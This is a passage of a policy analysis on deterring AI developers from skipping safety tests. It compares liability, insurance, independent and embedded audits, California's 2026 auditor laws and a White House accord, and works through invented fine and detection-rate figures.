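Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that underestimated the risk would then have to persuade an insurer to cover it. In comments to a California working group, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected to the suggestion that insurance could do this without liability, because a company that does not have to compensate its victims has little to insure.

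The main objection comes from experience with cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that cyber insurers largely failed to make their customers safer. Companies kept most incidents secret, so insurers had little data, and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers judged a company's security mostly by questionnaires, because more thorough checks would have driven customers to competitors. They had little idea which companies were careful, so they set most premiums by revenue or industry, and a company that improved its security saved little.

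Insurers supplied lawyers to manage investigations after a cyberattack, and some of these lawyers discouraged anyone from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the record helped a plaintiff. This made the problem worse, because the insurers then couldn't learn from their own claims. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same trouble, perhaps worse, since there is even less agreement about which AI safeguards work. They prefer compulsory reporting, which would at least build up data.

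Insurers have had some success. Tech Policy Press credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity when logging in) standard practice. But it is easier for an insurer to check whether a company uses multi-factor authentication than to notice that an AI developer skipped a test of one version of a model.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can reduce harm if legislators design the market carefully. He thinks it does so when insurers' efforts to make customers careful outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. He sees the most potential in covering catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a firm's customers, because market pressure does too little to make firms prevent these accidents and biases such as overconfidence are strongest. He proposes requiring a few large developers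 to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers. He would forbid a developer to insure itself through a subsidiary.

A single insurer can't lose customers to a rival with a shorter questionnaire, which answers one of Schwarcz and Wolff's objections. If the developers own the insurer, each also has a reason to worry if the others are careless. But they might all prefer a lenient inspector. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

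Insurers seem to be moving away from covering AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites an April 2026 report that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If nobody sold such cover, requiring AI developers to buy it would amount to a ban, so a government that wanted compulsory insurance would probably have to help create an insurer.

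### What an auditor would see

Of these proposals, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would give auditors the most access. Independent experts would check developers' safety and security claims against confidential information, including the model's internals, training records, the use of computing power, board papers and interviews with staff. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues think a conclusion about a fast-changing system can mislead within days or weeks, so each finding would lapse automatically when the facts behind it changed.

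Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much an outsider can trust them. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and they recommend it for all frontier AI. They want the leading developers to soon reach level 2, which gives auditors more confidential information and makes them less dependent on what the company tells them. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and they don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

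The level of audit matters for the skipped tests because the developer's safety report presents tests of an earlier version as if they covered the final one. A level 1 auditor who took the developer's word for which version it had tested would find nothing wrong. A level 2 auditor might compare the test logs with the release records, or ask the engineers. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often AI audits at any level catch a violation, so the chance could be 30% or 80%.

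Brundage and colleagues leave open who should pay for audits, but call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. In the meantime, they call for standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. The audits they propose carry no penalty of their own, so a bad report would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers, investors or the government acted on it.

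An auditor could also work inside the company all year. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic committed to *embedded evaluators*, outside experts stationed within the developer, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Such evaluators could notice before a release that the final tests were missing. But they would depend on the company's goodwill every day and may come to see its staff as colleagues. Because the commitment is voluntary, the developer could also remove them after an unwelcome report.

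### California's audits and the White House accord

On 9 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws about AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 lets a state agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that these auditors may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. The law gives them no right of access, so they would see only what the developer agreed to show them. A developer that fails the audit pays no fine under the law.

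The companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors who check compliance with state law to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that they may not review their own earlier work or use staff who were responsible for the audited subject at that company within the past year. They must keep their records for at least ten years, which could help an authority prove a violation long after a release. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. The law bars unregistered auditors starting in 2029, though Newsom has ordered the agency to open the register in 2027.

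California is therefore checking the auditors before it has given most developers a reason to use them. A developer that has skipped its tests is the least likely to volunteer for an audit. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, complained that the state was creating its own rules before national and international standards were ready. The laws would matter much more if they supplied auditors for a compulsory audit like the one Illinois will require.

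California may add such a duty. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom asked for recommendations, due by 16 November, on stationing designated auditors inside frontier developers to verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments. According to Mondaq, the recommendations were also to cover a government-verified "kill switch" and reporting incidents in which a developer loses control of a model.

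At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so the accord covers more of the leading developers than any state's voluntary scheme is likely to. But NDTV Profit noted that it has no legal force. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, and it is hard to predict how much harm either would do to the company. The auditor's value will depend on who chooses and pays it, and on whether it can publish a finding the company dislikes.

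The table compares the other proposals.

| Proposal | Who detects | Who pays | Access | Cost of failure to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bova and colleagues' private regulators | Licensed regulators | The developer, plus a government payment | Enough to give a 60% detection rate, by assumption | The regulator slows its work |
| Weil's liability | Victims and insurers | The developer, through premiums | Court-ordered documents and the insurer's conditions | Compensation and punitive damages |
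| Trout's insurer | A specialised insurer | The developer, through premiums | A condition of cover | A higher premium or no cover |
| Brundage and colleagues' audits | Independent auditors | Undecided | Deep access to confidential information | Depends on who acts on the report |
| SB 813 | Designated auditors | Usually the developer | By agreement | No fine |

### Combining a fine, liability and insurance

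None of these proposals needs to deter the invented firm alone. Let *a* be the chance that an audit finds the skipped tests, and suppose that the authority then always imposes a $300 million fine. Skipping the tests saves $200 million, so a fine alone deters the firm if

300*a* > 200

which means that *a* has to exceed 67%. The $15 million that skipping the tests adds to the firm's expected liability lowers the threshold to 62%.

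Now suppose the firm must carry $20 billion of insurance. The missing tests raise the chance of a claim by half a percentage point, so the insurer will charge $100 million more, but only if the auditor tells it about them. Each discovery then costs the firm $400 million, and the threshold falls to 50%. The 50% figure assumes that victims can claim only on the insurance. If they can also claim the rest of the $100 billion from the firm, it could still lose its own assets, and the threshold is 46%.

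These thresholds are too low if the authority fails to turn some findings into fines. An auditor inside the company makes tracing unnecessary, but the authority must still prove the violation and impose a penalty. In the original example, it had a 70% chance of proving a violation and, if it succeeded, a 70% chance of imposing a penalty. The combined chance of 49% reduces the expected cost of a discovery from $300 million to $147 million.

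| What the firm faces | Threshold for *a* if every finding leads to a fine | Threshold for *a* if 49% do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | 67% | Impossible |
| Fine and liability | 62% | Impossible |
| Fine and insurance | 50% | 81% |
| Fine, insurance and liability | 46% | 75% |

In the right-hand column, the fine doesn't deter without insurance, even with a perfect auditor. Insurance helps so much there because an insurer can raise a premium without proving anything in court. A good audit report would also be evidence in court, so the real chance of a fine may lie between the two columns.

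Finding the gap before release also helps if an embedded evaluator can make the developer run the tests before it releases the model, because the developer loses the $200 million saving as well as paying any fine. The fine alone is then enough to deter the developer if the chance of detection is at least 40% and every finding leads to a fine. If only 49% of findings do, the chance of detection must be at least about 58%. The power to delay a release deters more here than $20 billion of insurance, but it is also the power a developer would be most reluctant to give an outsider.

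The $300 million fine is far above what any American state allows. Under California's $1 million maximum, an auditor who always found the gap would add $101 million to the firm's costs. The $15 million of liability brings the total to $116 million, and the firm would still skip the tests. The EU's maximum is 3% of yearly turnover, which reaches $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion.

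### Auditors who keep quiet

The value of *a* depends on whether the auditor notices the gap and whether the auditor reports it. An AI auditor who noticed every gap but reported only 35% of them, the rate among Gujarat's pollution auditors before the reform, would fall short of every threshold in the table. An auditor who reported 86% of the gaps they noticed, the rate after the reform, would have to notice about 58% of all gaps to reach the 50% threshold.

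An auditor makes the same kind of calculation as the firm. Say that keeping quiet would bring it $20 million of future work from the developer, and that a second team has a 20% chance of exposing the silence. The auditor keeps quiet unless exposure would cost it more than $80 million:

80% × $20 million = 20% × $80 million

If the chance of exposure were 50%, a loss of $20 million would be enough. (These figures are invented.) A large accounting firm might lose more than $80 million if it lost its registration in California, but a small AI specialist could close and its staff could find other jobs. Re-checking small auditors' work is therefore more useful than threatening them. The vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues recommend uses the same idea, since an auditor loses its fee if it misses a problem that is later discovered.

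### Insurers who guess

If the insurer believed that the tests reduced the chance of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points, it would raise the premium by $20 million, and the threshold for the fine and insurance would rise from 50% to about 63%. If it ignored the audit and charged every developer by revenue, as many cyber insurers did, the threshold would return to 67%. That is worse than the 62% without insurance, because the policy protects the firm's own assets and so removes the $15 million incentive.

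A legislator who doubts that insurers can price the risk could also let victims pursue the firm's assets. The law could also fix the surcharge for a failed audit. This would work much like an extra fine, but nobody would have to go to court first. Like a fine, it could punish a firm for an auditor's mistake.

### Safe harbours that grow old

A *safe harbour* protects a company from liability if it meets a stated standard. SB 813 originally included one. The law firm Pillsbury described the 2025 bill as giving certified developers a "certification shield", a defence against some civil claims. The final law offers much weaker protection. In a lawsuit about harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the meaning of this wording unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a point in the developer's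 favour.

The stronger version would have mattered little to the hypothetical firm, because liability gives that firm an incentive of at most $15 million. It would matter far more to a developer able to pay the full $100 billion. Skipping the tests raises that developer's expected liability by $500 million. If victims can be expected to win, this deters the developer without any fine or audit, but a safe harbour could remove the whole amount.

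The danger increases as the standard ages. Suppose auditors certify a developer in 2027 under a standard that requires tests for hacking ability, and a year later researchers discover a new way for models to do damage. The standard doesn't yet require a test for it, so the auditor has no gap to report, the authority can't impose a fine and the insurer doesn't raise the premium. The safe harbour removes the fear of a lawsuit, which may be the developer's only financial reason to run the new test.

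Developers have some grounds for seeking legal protection for audits, because a report that lists a company's failures helps anyone suing it, and few companies will volunteer for a thorough audit without some protection. A limited safe harbour might protect a developer from punitive damages but still require it to compensate its victims. It might also cover only the dangers the auditor examined, and expire when the model or the standard changes.

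### Competitors outside the regime

A developer that delays a release to run its tests may lose customers to a rival that runs none. If that raised the invented firm's gain from skipping the tests to $350 million, the chance of detection needed for the fine and insurance to deter it would rise from 50% to 88%. If the gain exceeded $400 million, no audit would be enough. If the firm complied anyway and its customers moved to the less careful rival, the public might be no safer.

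A larger fine can restore deterrence for the firms a state can reach, but it also gives them more reason to leave. In Tsoy's model, overly strict rules can push the provider out of the market. Bova and colleagues suggest adding voluntary agreements among developers, which auditors could help enforce. But developers would have little reason to agree on precautions that protect only outsiders, so the government would still have to require those precautions. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national standards based on what an AI model can do, which would at least put American developers under the same rules.

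Competition also weakens the incentive to invent better tests, because a developer pays for the research while its rivals can copy much of the result. Weil, who is otherwise optimistic about lawsuits, concedes in a piece for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone can't solve this problem. Tsoy's analysis suggests subsidizing the provider's safety work, partly through taxes on the companies that benefit. A government could use the same money to develop tests that every auditor may use, so that auditors would depend less on developers for tests.
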